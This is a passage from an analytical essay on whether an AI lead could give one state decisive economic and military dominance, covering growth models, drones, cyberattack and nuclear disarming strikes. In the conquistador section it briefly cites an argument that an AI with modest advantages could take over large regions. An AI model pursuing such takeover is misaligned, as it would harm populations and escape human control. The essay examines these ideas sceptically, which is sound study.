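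Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes a more cautious calculation that assumes no new technology beyond AGI. He starts from official American tables that list what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and the equipment and buildings each one used. He uses these to work out how much steel, electricity, machinery and so on it takes to make more of everything, including the robots and chips that would replace workers. He then uses a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if it reinvested all its output.

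An economy staffed by robots could double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and because there is little point in building factories without workers available to staff them. A robot that cost $30,000 and worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

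Binder also replies to the objection that some work will be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This assumes people can move to the remaining tasks, which may take time if those tasks need rare skills. He is less worried about raw materials, because mining is only about 1 per cent of output and could become much more expensive without slowing growth much.

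Binder estimates that overall production would take several years to double for the first time, because robots and the machines for making them are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, give a more detailed picture of that early period for the research institute Epoch AI. The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The scarcest part would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer now made went into humanoids, the world could build about 500,000 a year. Denain and Rivière suppose that demand for robots leaps at the end of 2027 because robots can by then do most manual work. They think the world could then clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly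 5 to 10 million.

Ten million robots working around the clock would put in about as many hours as 42 million people working 40-hour weeks, or a little over 1 per cent of the world's workforce. To make that many in a year, manufacturers would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the expansion, and they don't count robots building other robots, so their numbers could be too low. They based their estimates partly on wartime production. For example, growth in the annual output of American fighter planes rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year.

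These figures matter because a lead in software is much shorter than the time it takes to build an industry. At one doubling a year, a lead of seven months, the gap by which Chinese models have trailed American ones, would multiply the leader's output by 1.5. Binder points out that a two-year head start would multiply it by 4. If a country with a quarter of world output doubled twice while everyone else stood still, it would have about 57 per cent, enough to pass Davidson's threshold. But if the others then began doubling at the same rate, the leader's share would stop rising. To reach 99 per cent, it would need a head start of about eight doublings, which would take eight years at Binder's pace, or two months if output doubled every week.

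The leader in software might not lead in industry. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race. One reason to take this seriously, according to Denain and Rivière, is that a new factory can take as little as six to nine months to build in China but usually takes two years or more in the West. American firms could narrow the gap by converting existing car plants, which takes six to ten months.

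Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. If a company acquired machines and buildings worth $1 trillion and doubled them every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion worth, more than the rest of the world's roughly $400 trillion. He thought monthly doubling was unlikely soon after AGI and expected a doubling to take about a year. He later added that monthly doubling would be more plausible if a software intelligence explosion came first. The company would also have to keep its monopoly on the best AI throughout and persuade its government not to interfere.

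Shares of world GDP may be a poor guide to power in such a period. When machines make more machines, their prices collapse, and a country's output in dollars can grow much less than its output of steel or drones. Binder measures physical output for this reason. A leading country could make most of the world's weapons with well under half of world GDP. It could also have most of world GDP because it sold expensive services that would be of little use in a war.

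### Taking resources in space

Growth on Earth will eventually run into limits, and a leader that stopped growing would give others time to catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could avoid this by using a temporary lead to take resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have an enormous advantage over everyone who stayed on Earth.

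He describes two ways this could matter. If the first country to reach a resource could keep the others out, a country with 60 per cent of world output might take more than 90 per cent of the solar system. If each country took resources in proportion to its output, shares would stay the same but become much harder to change afterwards. A country that reached 90 per cent of world output through better technology would normally lose some of that share as others learned the same technology. If it took 90 per cent of the solar system in the meantime, it could keep its position even after everyone's technology was equally good.

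Nobody knows whether the first to arrive could keep others out, and Davidson doesn't try to settle it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim celestial bodies, though a state close to dominating the world might not feel bound by it. Using all that energy would also take a long time. A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings, which would take 30 years at one doubling a year. Claiming the energy could be much quicker than using it, but the country would need military superiority in space to enforce its claim. Space resources therefore better explain how a dominant country could stay dominant than how it would become dominant.

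### RAND's model of leader and follower

Davidson's equation is built so that the larger economy pulls away. Tobias Sytsma, of the American research organisation RAND, built a model in which a lead can either grow or shrink. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) defines its title term as a situation in which feedback widens an early economic lead until the follower cannot restore balance. Sytsma adds that having this advantage doesn't mean a country can force others to obey it.

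The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. T is the gap in the quality of AI technology, D the gap in how widely each bloc has deployed AI in its economy, and H the gap in hardware, such as chips, data centres and power. Each gap is a logarithm, so zero means the blocs are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change at these rates:

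- T changes at the rate aT + βD
- D changes at the rate ρT + bD − τ·max(D − H, 0)
- H changes at the rate μY + cH

Y is the gap in income. If investment adjusts quickly and there is enough hardware, Y is just T + D.

The numbers a, b and c describe how each gap affects its own growth. When a is negative, the follower copies the leader's technology faster than the leader can exploit it, and the gap shrinks. At −0.14, it would halve in about five years if no other term affected it. When a is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI, and the gap grows. Sytsma always makes b and c negative. The other terms link the gaps. The leader learns from using AI widely (β), good AI is easier to deploy (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). The term with τ holds back deployment when there isn't enough hardware, and the leader then learns only from the AI its hardware can run.

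If hardware is plentiful, the gaps shrink to nothing when both of these conditions hold:

a + b < 0 and ab > βρ

To illustrate the second condition, suppose a and b are both −0.2, so that each gap would close by itself, and their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, and the follower catches up. If β and ρ are both 0.9, their product is 0.81, which is more than 0.04. The leader then pulls away, even though its technology keeps leaking to the follower, because it gains experience from using AI faster than the follower can copy it.

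A shortage of hardware slows the leader but doesn't necessarily stop it from pulling away from the follower. Its lead can still grow if βμ is greater than a(c + μ), because its higher income buys more chips, the chips let it use more AI, and it learns from using them. With a and c at −0.2, β at 0.9 and μ at 0.1, βμ is 0.09 and a(c + μ) is only 0.02, so the lead grows. In the model, slow investment delays this process but generally doesn't prevent it.

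Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about 21 per cent, the blocs converged. In about 28 per cent, the lead was self-widening, but the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years. In about 51 per cent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If a leader that rich spent a tenth of its annual income on hardware, that would be ten times the follower's entire annual output.

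A longer head start hardly affected whether the blocs converged, because that depends on the feedback between them, but it increased how far they diverged. Under fast investment, the gap reached 100-fold in 46 per cent of simulations with a 3-month head start and in 62 per cent with a 24-month one.

In 96 per cent of the simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, AI progress was self-reinforcing, and the gap took about ten years on average to develop. In nearly all the others, the gap depended on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware.

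Sytsma then tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The most forceful policy he considered, strong "full-stack denial", combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures that make it harder for the leader to build more hardware. It prevented a 100-fold gap in 11.5 per cent of the cases in which AI progress sped up further AI progress, and in 92.8 per cent of the roughly 80 cases in which it didn't. Limiting the leader's access to third countries' markets prevented such a gap in only 0.8 and 19.3 per cent of these cases, respectively.

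Denial does poorly when AI progress feeds on itself partly because of how Sytsma defined the policy. Strong denial lowers a by only 0.06, so an a of 0.3 falls to 0.24 and the gap still grows. A policy that did more to slow the leader's research would have done better in the model. The simulations show that it is hard to stop self-reinforcing growth by slowing other parts of the economy, which seems right, but they can't show how much a real policy would slow that growth.

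### Why the 51 per cent is not a probability

These results don't mean that a leader has a 51 per cent chance of becoming 100 times as rich as its rival, because they depend on how Sytsma chose the unknown numbers. He drew most of them at random from wide ranges, with every value in a range equally likely. The range for *a* was −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of that range is positive, and the conditions for convergence can't both hold when *a* is positive, so his choice of range made most of the simulations diverge.

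His counts show roughly how much this matters. About 2,500 of the 4,000 simulations must have had a positive a, and 1,942 of those, or 78 per cent, reached a 100-fold gap. Of the 1,500 or so with a negative a, only 82 did, or between 5 and 6 per cent. Somebody who thought there was a one-in-ten chance that AI progress would feed on itself in this way would use the same simulations and get about a 13 per cent chance of a 100-fold gap.

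The top of the range for a is a guess. Sytsma took Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automated research could speed up AI software. He assumed that half of the software progress would count towards the technology gap and that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up after others had copied what they could. If the leader kept a tenth instead, the top of the range would be about 0.2. He set the ranges for β and ρ at 0 to 1 without historical evidence, because there is none. These ranges favour the leader, since βρ averages 0.25, while ab can never be more than about 0.11 when a and b are both negative.

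The model also leaves out much of what could help the follower. It has no explicit trade, so it can't represent a case like Davidson's German factory. It also assumes that copying gets no faster as the gap widens, although the follower would have more to copy and more reason to try. Sytsma notes that if copying did speed up, the gap could eventually stop growing, though it would still be very large. His example of a 100-fold gap starts from two blocs of equal size. That could describe the United States and China, or one state that already had half of the world's output, but not a country with a quarter of it facing everyone else.

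In the model, a country can pull away from a rival through deployment and investment, without an intelligence explosion, and the rival may not catch up even as technology spreads. How likely this is depends on a few numbers that nobody has measured.

### The case for slower growth

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) reviews several of their reasons. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found that AI could greatly increase innovation, but that the stages still needing people might limit growth. William Nordhaus looked for signs that computing was about to push the economy into unlimited growth and concluded that it was not, though it might in the longer run. Thorstad's point that good ideas become harder to find applies to the wider economy too. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to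 add only 0.10 to 0.16 percentage points to annual growth over a decade.

These economists aren't all answering the same question. Acemoglu's estimate covers the coming decade, and Binder objects that it in effect assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. He also argues that it doesn't matter if new ideas are getting harder to find, as long as an economy can grow just by building more robots with existing technology. That is a good argument about how large an economy can get, but it doesn't show that one country could dominate the others. Once two countries are both growing by copying machines, the ratio between their economies stays the same. To widen it, the leader needs accelerating growth, which requires new ideas, so how hard they are to find still matters. Bottlenecks matter more too, because an economy held back by its slowest part gets little extra growth from being large.

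Sytsma's earlier model gives a middle estimate. It compares economic growth from 2025 to 2045 in a world where AI only assists people with growth in one where AI can replace them entirely. Replacing people added an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, but the median was 2.6 because a few simulations with extremely fast growth raised the average. By 2045, the economy where AI could replace people was on average about 3.6 times as large as the other.

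Suppose that a country with a quarter of world output adopted autonomous AI in 2025 and every other country refused to use it for the next 20 years. If the country's economy ended up 3.6 times as large as it would otherwise have been, it would have about 55 per cent of world output. With the median gain in growth, it would have about 36 per cent, which would easily make it the largest economy in the world but leave it well short of half of world output.

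## Turning an AI lead into military superiority

If one state produced a third of the world's output, the other states together could still buy twice as many weapons. To defeat them all in a war without nuclear weapons, that state would have to get much more fighting power out of each dollar. AI might help by controlling large numbers of cheap weapons, finding targets and planning attacks faster, breaking into enemy computers, or speeding up the invention of new weapons.

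### Lanchester's square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple rule for trading numbers against quality during the First World War. Suppose two forces shoot at each other and every unit can aim at any enemy unit. Each side then loses units at a rate equal to the enemy's numbers times the enemy's quality, meaning the number of kills each enemy unit makes per hour. If the two forces have x and y units, with qualities a and b, then

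a·x² − b·y²

stays the same throughout the battle, and the first side wins if it is positive. Fighting strength is therefore quality times the square of numbers. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A force one-third the size of its opponent needs nine times the quality just to be equal.

The RAND study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) applies Lanchester's square law to aircraft. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes the study's example, in which 300 autonomous jets, each nine times as lethal as a drone, fight 950 cheap drones. The jets have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones have 950², or 902,500. The drones win, with about 300 left. Similarly, in 1945 Germany's Me 262 jet was roughly nine times as lethal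 as the American P-51 Mustang, but three times as many Mustangs were enough to offset that advantage.

AI can make aircraft much cheaper by replacing the pilot. The RAND team estimates that a robotic fighter would cost between a fourth and a fifth as much as China's crewed J-20. For the same money, a country could buy 4.7 times as many robotic fighters, and each crewed jet would need to be 22 times as good to compensate.

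A country with a quarter of the world's forces that fought the other three-quarters would be outnumbered three to one, as the German jets were. It would need nine times the quality to match its enemies if they fought together, but only a little over three times the quality to beat three equal rivals one after another, because the squares of their numbers would add up to 3 instead of 9. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team thinks a ninefold advantage is probably about the most anyone can have over a sophisticated opponent. If that is right, the country could defeat its rivals through quality alone if they fought separately, but hardly if they united.

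Real battles depart from the law because its assumptions rarely hold. Artillery often fires into an area rather than at particular targets, so a larger force gives it more to hit, and strength then grows only in proportion to numbers. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that vehicles packed too closely together get in each other's way and make artillery more effective. Troops also hide, dig in, receive reinforcements and retreat. The daily losses at Kursk and in the Ardennes, two large Second World War battles, fit the square law badly. Even the Mustangs often won by catching the jets as they took off or landed, and Germany was short of fuel and trained pilots.

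### Cheap drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of cheap weapons used in large numbers. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. The drones were still worth using because they were cheap.

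Jamming is one of the main reasons drones fail. Many Ukrainian drones can now fly the last few hundred metres to the target on their own if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The software locks on to a patch of the camera image and steers towards it, a technique that more expensive weapons have used since the 1970s. Ukraine's long-range drones can fly up to 600 miles without satellite navigation by comparing the ground below with stored images.

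Effective drones do not require a frontier AI model, so a country can be years behind in AI research and still have them. They do require factories, many of them in China, that make motors, batteries and cameras, and engineers who can change a design within weeks when the enemy finds a countermeasure. An American lead in AI software would not by itself produce a lead in manufacturing or in the speed of redesign.

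So far, drones have done more to help the weaker side hold on than to help either side conquer. A guest on ChinaTalk's *Trump's Pivot to Putin* said in early 2025 that the artillery gap between Russia and Ukraine had closed and that strike drones had greatly improved Ukraine's position. The front has moved slowly, partly because both sides use drones to watch it constantly and attack whatever moves. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, emphasises in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz* that many countries now have at least simple versions of precise long-range weapons.

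A military that has not adapted to drones can still lose badly. In a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025, about ten Ukrainians playing the enemy used drones to "destroy" 17 armoured vehicles in half a day, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) think large numbers of cheap drones could let the United States defeat a major power whose forces are larger. An opponent could use the same weapons, so the advantage would go to whoever had more of them and could replace them faster.

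### Finding targets and giving orders

AI can already speed up the search for targets. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks reports that American forces made 13,000 strikes in a 38-day campaign, or about 340 a day. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for using AI to analyse intelligence, claims to have since raised the pace of targeting to 5,000 targets in one day. At that rate, it could have produced the targets for the whole campaign in less than three days. The number of strikes would then be limited by the supply of bombs, aircraft and people to check that the targets were real.

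To use such a system, a military needs sensors that cover the battlefield, communications that survive jamming, and databases that different services can share. These usually take years to build, and the enemy will try to feed them false information. Burdette and colleagues describe "fog of war machines", which would use AI to coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed to avoid satellites. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), which draws its lessons from Ukraine, also treats AI as both a problem and an opportunity for deceivers.

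The RAND team gives two reasons why even a superintelligence might fail to see through this. First, combining reports from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method of solving it is always both fast and exact. Second, no intelligence can analyse information that it doesn't have. The second reason is much stronger, because people find good enough answers to NP-hard problems every day, such as when planning delivery routes. But a much better AI might also notice clues that nobody had thought to hide.

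AI could help commanders make plans as well as find targets. In a US Air Force experiment in 2025, AI produced more plans in seconds than officers did in a quarter of an hour, though some of its plans would not have worked. In a report described by The Washington Times (2026), two executives of Scale AI, which sells AI to the military, concede that existing language models mostly help junior staff summarise emails and draft memos. The company has no obvious reason to belittle its current products, though it does have an interest in presenting its next ones as a great advance.

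In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) expects staffs to spend less time gathering information and more time judging what it means and how uncertain it is. A faster staff helps only if the units below it can act on its orders. The RAND team doubts that one highly capable machine would run an entire war from headquarters, because headquarters and units at the front each know things the other doesn't. They expect armies to keep the present system, in which senior commanders set the aims and local ones decide how to achieve them.

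### When more weapons help the defender

If AI makes weapons cheap, both sides may have far more of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that a buildup on both sides can favour attack at first and defence later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

In one model of an invasion, the attacker can strike anywhere along a border and the defender doesn't know where. So the defender spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker packs as many as it can into a few places. The main example has ten places to strike. The attacker needs twice the defender's force at a place to break through, and neither side can usefully put more than one unit of force in one place.

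They apply the same idea to software. The attacker and defender both search for flaws in the defender's programs. The defender repairs the flaws it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. The table shows the results for a border with ten places and a program with ten flaws when both sides make the same effort.

| Effort by each side | Force that breaks through | Flaws only the attacker knows |
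|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

At first the defense has many gaps, and more effort lets the attacker exploit more of them, but later the defender has covered nearly everything. The Allies' landing in Normandy in 1944 depended on such gaps, since Germany had to spread its troops over many beaches. With far more troops, Germany could have defended every plausible landing place.

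The pattern doesn't hold for every weapon. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of missing. On average, five out of ten missiles get through, or 500 out of 1,000. More missiles on both sides therefore keep helping the attacker, unless the defender can fill the air so densely that nothing passes. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that interceptors can do this, because the interceptors would interfere with each other. They think defensive drones might, since drones could hover around a target and fight several attackers in turn, but they consider this far from certain.

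The rivals of a would-be dominant state may therefore not need to match its numbers. In the invasion model, an attacker with ten units gets six through against a defender with two. Against a defender with five, it gets none through, and adding more attackers doesn't help because there is no room for them. The leader could break even a fully manned line if its weapons were so good that it needed only half the defender's force at each place. A lead in AI would then have to make each weapon much better, as well as cheaper.

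### Cyberattack

AI's effect on cyberattacks is easier to measure because researchers can test models on practice networks. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has found that advanced models are rapidly getting better at carrying out cyber tasks without help, and that the best can complete long, multi-step attacks in simulations. Practice networks often have no one defending them, so success in a test doesn't show that a model could disable a well-defended army.

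Defenders can use the same models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools for finding software flaws may help both sides. The RAND team expects AI to favour defenders eventually, mainly because it will write programs with fewer flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that if both sides use similar tools, they are more likely to find the same flaws, which also helps the defender.

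*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes the opposite sequence, in which the defender starts with the advantage but later loses it. Its model compares how much another unit of attacking AI raises the danger with how much another unit of defensive AI lowers it. Defensive AI also gives the attacker something new to exploit, so the more a defender relies on it, the more each unit of attacking AI can achieve. For example, an enemy that took over the program guarding a network could do more harm than one that got past it.

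The speed of AI may matter less than it seems. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) points out that defenders can slow things down, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky actions, and that attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms. A bigger danger is that many organisations won't defend themselves at all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that investment helps the defence only if organisations make it. A country could protect its military networks and still leave its hospitals and power companies vulnerable.

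Even a successful cyberattack rarely wins a war. Attackers need detailed knowledge of particular machines, and may spend months gaining access that the victim can cut off in a day. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz, used four previously unknown flaws in Windows and wrecked many centrifuges, but Iran replaced them. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, but the Ukrainian army found other ways to communicate. To take advantage of such disruption, an attacker would have to strike with other forces while it lasted. A state with much better AI might be able to disrupt everything at once, and no existing case rules this out.

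### Faster weapons research

AI might help the leading state most by inventing weapons that its rivals could not counter. In a paper on international security, OpenAI imagines AI speeding up research on undersea sensors tenfold from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made about a century's worth of progress at the old rate, while navies would still be receiving submarines they had ordered long before.

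A state that used AI to design better weapons would still have to build and test them. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2025 that major American weapons programmes took almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. If design took a third of that time and AI made it instantaneous, the programme would still take about eight years. AI could shorten the rest by running factories and simulating tests, but developers would still have to test materials until they fail, run real engines, and try out pilots or software in unfamiliar conditions.

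Some inventions would need much less construction. A new way of hacking or guiding existing drones might reach the field through a software update. An AI lead would probably benefit a state's military first in software, then in small, cheap machines, and only much later in ships and aircraft.

### The conquistadors and the Gulf War

People who expect AI to bring decisive superiority often appeal to history. As Amadori and colleagues note, *Superintelligence Strategy* compares a state that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that small groups with modest advantages in technology and experience had taken over large regions, so an AI might not need an overwhelming lead to do the same.

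Small Spanish forces conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, but they could not have taken or held them without local allies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. By then he had tens of thousands of local allies who wanted to be rid of the Aztecs, and smallpox had killed a large part of the city's people. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men, but he had arrived just after an Inca civil war.

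Kokotajlo can accept these facts, because an AI leader could also find allies and exploit civil wars, and it would understand its enemies better than they understood it. The comparison works less well for states that have had years of warning and own the previous generation of the same technology. Spain did much worse where local people had time to adapt. The Mapuche of southern Chile, for example, learned to fight with horses and stayed independent for about three centuries. The comparison is also better evidence of how a small force can use political divisions than of what technology can do alone.

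Aschenbrenner's preferred example is the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. He attributes the result to a lead of 20 or 30 years in technologies such as guided bombs, sensors and stealth aircraft. Fewer than 300 coalition soldiers died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis by his estimate. That is a ratio of more than 65 to one, far above the ninefold advantage in the RAND team's example.

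The Gulf War is a better comparison, since both sides had modern armies and Iraq's had recently fought for eight years. It shows that a technological lead of a few decades can be enough for a crushing victory. Kokotajlo's calculation about rapid progress depends on the same premise. If AI allowed a state with a lead of a few months to make decades of military progress in that time, and the state could field the results, the Gulf War would be a fair guide to a conventional battle.

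The coalition also had advantages besides technology. The military scholar Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that its technology mattered so much because the Iraqis made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly and failing to post proper lookouts. A more skilful army would have suffered much less from the same weapons. The coalition also had nearly six months to assemble its forces in Saudi Arabia without interference, and it fought in open desert. It had trained for years with its new weapons, so it had already turned its technological lead into equipment and skill.

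### Invention and adoption

Horowitz generalised this point in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). His adoption-capacity theory holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. States often find the money more easily than the will to reorganise. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flat deck in 1918, but the United States and Japan used carriers far more effectively in the Second World War. France had about as many tanks as Germany in 1940, but Germany concentrated its tanks, equipped them with radios and defeated France in six weeks.

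Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that armies often trust new technology too much or too little. In a hype period, they fail to catch its errors. Later there may be a trust gap, when people avoid the technology even though it works. He notes that inventors offered navies submarines about a century before German submarines proved their worth in 1914. He also says that the difficulty of testing AI in critical systems is a main obstacle for the American military. An army that skipped the tests could field AI sooner, but the AI might fail in battle.

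Jeffrey Ding makes a similar case about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a country becomes powerful by widely adopting general-purpose technologies, which are useful in many industries, even if other countries lead in inventing them. Germany led in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States trained far more ordinary engineers and spread machine tools across its industries. Japan led in much of electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, which used computers more widely. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) reports that the OpenAI paper also gives more weight to economic strength and general-purpose technology than to particular weapons.

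Recent writing on the American military mostly supports this view. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that the country's problem in military AI is its institutions, not its technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends recruiting more technically able soldiers, rewarding honest reports of what fails, and modernising tests without abolishing them. Clark, Patt and Crone of the Hudson Institute expect the advantage to go to whichever country first builds a military that can learn and adapt fast enough. All of these writers are proposing reforms, so they are not neutral judges of whether reform matters, but Ukraine's experience supports the same conclusion.

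Adoption is especially important because AI leads are short. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, argues that rivals can now copy AI ideas within months or weeks. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, which is less time than most armies need to buy complicated technology and learn to use it. If the trailing state reorganised its forces faster, it could field a technology before the state that invented it.

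A supporter of the dominance view can answer that all of this evidence concerns tools that people have to learn to use. AGI could write the manuals, train the soldiers, connect the databases and operate the weapons itself. That would remove much of the delay, so historical cases may be a poor guide. But generals and politicians would still have to decide to let a new system command weapons before they had seen it work in a war, and the more capable it was, the more they would have to worry about controlling it. A frightened government might hand over control quickly, but a government that was already ahead would have less reason to hurry.

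### Governing a defeated country

A state that defeated every foreign army would still have to rule people who didn't want to be ruled. The United States and its allies defeated Iraq's army in about three weeks in 2003 and then fought insurgents for years. In Afghanistan, they removed the Taliban from power in 2001, but the Taliban regained it 20 years later. Technology gave the occupiers an enormous advantage in battle in both countries, but it helped much less with identifying insurgents or building a government that people would obey.

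Planners have often used a rule of thumb of about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. That meant around 500,000 for Iraq, far more than the coalition ever sent. It would mean 28 million for China and nearly 160 million for everyone outside the United States. No country could supply forces of that size from its own people.

Robots might do this policing instead. A robot that never rests works as many hours as about four people, so fewer than 7 million robots could replace 28 million police. At the production rate in Denain and Rivière's higher forecast for 2030, that many could be built in a year. Policing everyone outside the United States would take about 38 million robots. The robots would also have to tell a rebel from a farmer and act sensibly in a crowd, which is much harder than most factory work.

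Automated forces would also reduce the occupier's military deaths, which often turn voters against an occupation and lead governments to abandon it. AI could search through phone calls, payments and camera images for people planning attacks, so the occupier would depend less on local informers. The population could still sabotage power lines and communications, hide people, and refuse to work. Refusing to work has historically been an effective form of resistance because an occupier usually wants a functioning economy, but it would lose most of its effect if machines did the work.

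Automation would probably close much of the gap in numbers and some of the gap in information, but it would do little to make people accept foreign rule. Brutality might not make up for that, since the Soviet war in Afghanistan killed perhaps a million people and the Soviet army still withdrew. However, the leading state might not need to govern fully. If it wanted only to stop others from building rival AI, it could watch chip factories and large data centres and leave everything else to local governments. This would be easier than occupation because there are far fewer of these sites than towns, and they are much harder to hide than guerrillas.

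## Whether AI could disarm a nuclear-armed rival

A country with the best armed forces could still lose its cities to a much weaker enemy, because nuclear missiles can destroy them without first defeating the army that defends them. North Korea has less than half as many people as South Korea and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a determined great power could probably have overrun a country like that unless a strong ally protected it. Today, North Korea's nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely.

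A state leading in AI that wanted to rule nuclear-armed states against their will would have to remove the protection their weapons give them. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do this. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a lead of a couple of years would let a country destroy its rival's military power without taking significant casualties. James Fearon argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI would have to provide either a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence, and he expects neither.

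To disarm a nuclear-armed rival, an attacker could destroy its weapons, block the order to fire them, or shoot down the missiles after launch. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also covers AI risk, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said they thought all three would remain very hard. They were much less sure about a world in which AI goes from below human level to far above it within months.

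### Why destroying 99 per cent is not enough

Suppose a country has 200 launchers and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average, two survive. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance that none survives is 0.99 to the 200th power, or about 13 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.97 per cent against each launcher, or about one miss in 3,900.

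| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that none of 50 survives | Chance that none of 200 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | almost zero |
| 99% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 98% |

Small arsenals are much easier to destroy completely, so better AI would probably threaten North Korea's weapons long before it threatened Russia's. But the type of launcher also matters. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. Britain keeps its whole arsenal on submarines and usually has only one on patrol, so its deterrent depends on one target that is extremely hard to find.

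In a real attack, failures to disable launchers wouldn't be independent, and this can help the attacker. In an extreme case, one cyberattack has a 99 per cent chance of disabling all 200 launchers and a 1 per cent chance of disabling none. Two launchers still survive on average, but the chance that none survives is 99 per cent, compared with 13 per cent if failures were independent. Retaliation is therefore much less likely, but if it came, it could involve all 200 launchers instead of a few.

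A single cause of failure that affects every strike can also limit the attacker. Suppose the attacker has a 99.97 per cent chance of destroying each launcher if its tracking sensors work, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the enemy has fooled them. Its chance of destroying every launcher is then about 85 per cent, and adding weapons cannot raise it above 90 per cent.

The attacker would also find it very hard to know its odds of success. To be 95 per cent confident that it would miss no more than one launcher in 3,900, it would need nearly 12,000 realistic tests without a failure. Although it could test a missile against a dummy silo, it couldn't rehearse a surprise attack on another country's entire nuclear force. Fearon puts great weight on this problem, and doesn't see how even an AGI could reliably estimate the odds of an operation that has thousands of uncertain steps and can't be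 rehearsed.

All this assumes the attacker can't accept any retaliation. According to Winter-Levy, most academic strategists think destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the other 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. But American policy has long followed damage limitation, the idea that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, published by NIDS, a Japanese defence ministry institute, describes an optimistic view at the other extreme, that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough.

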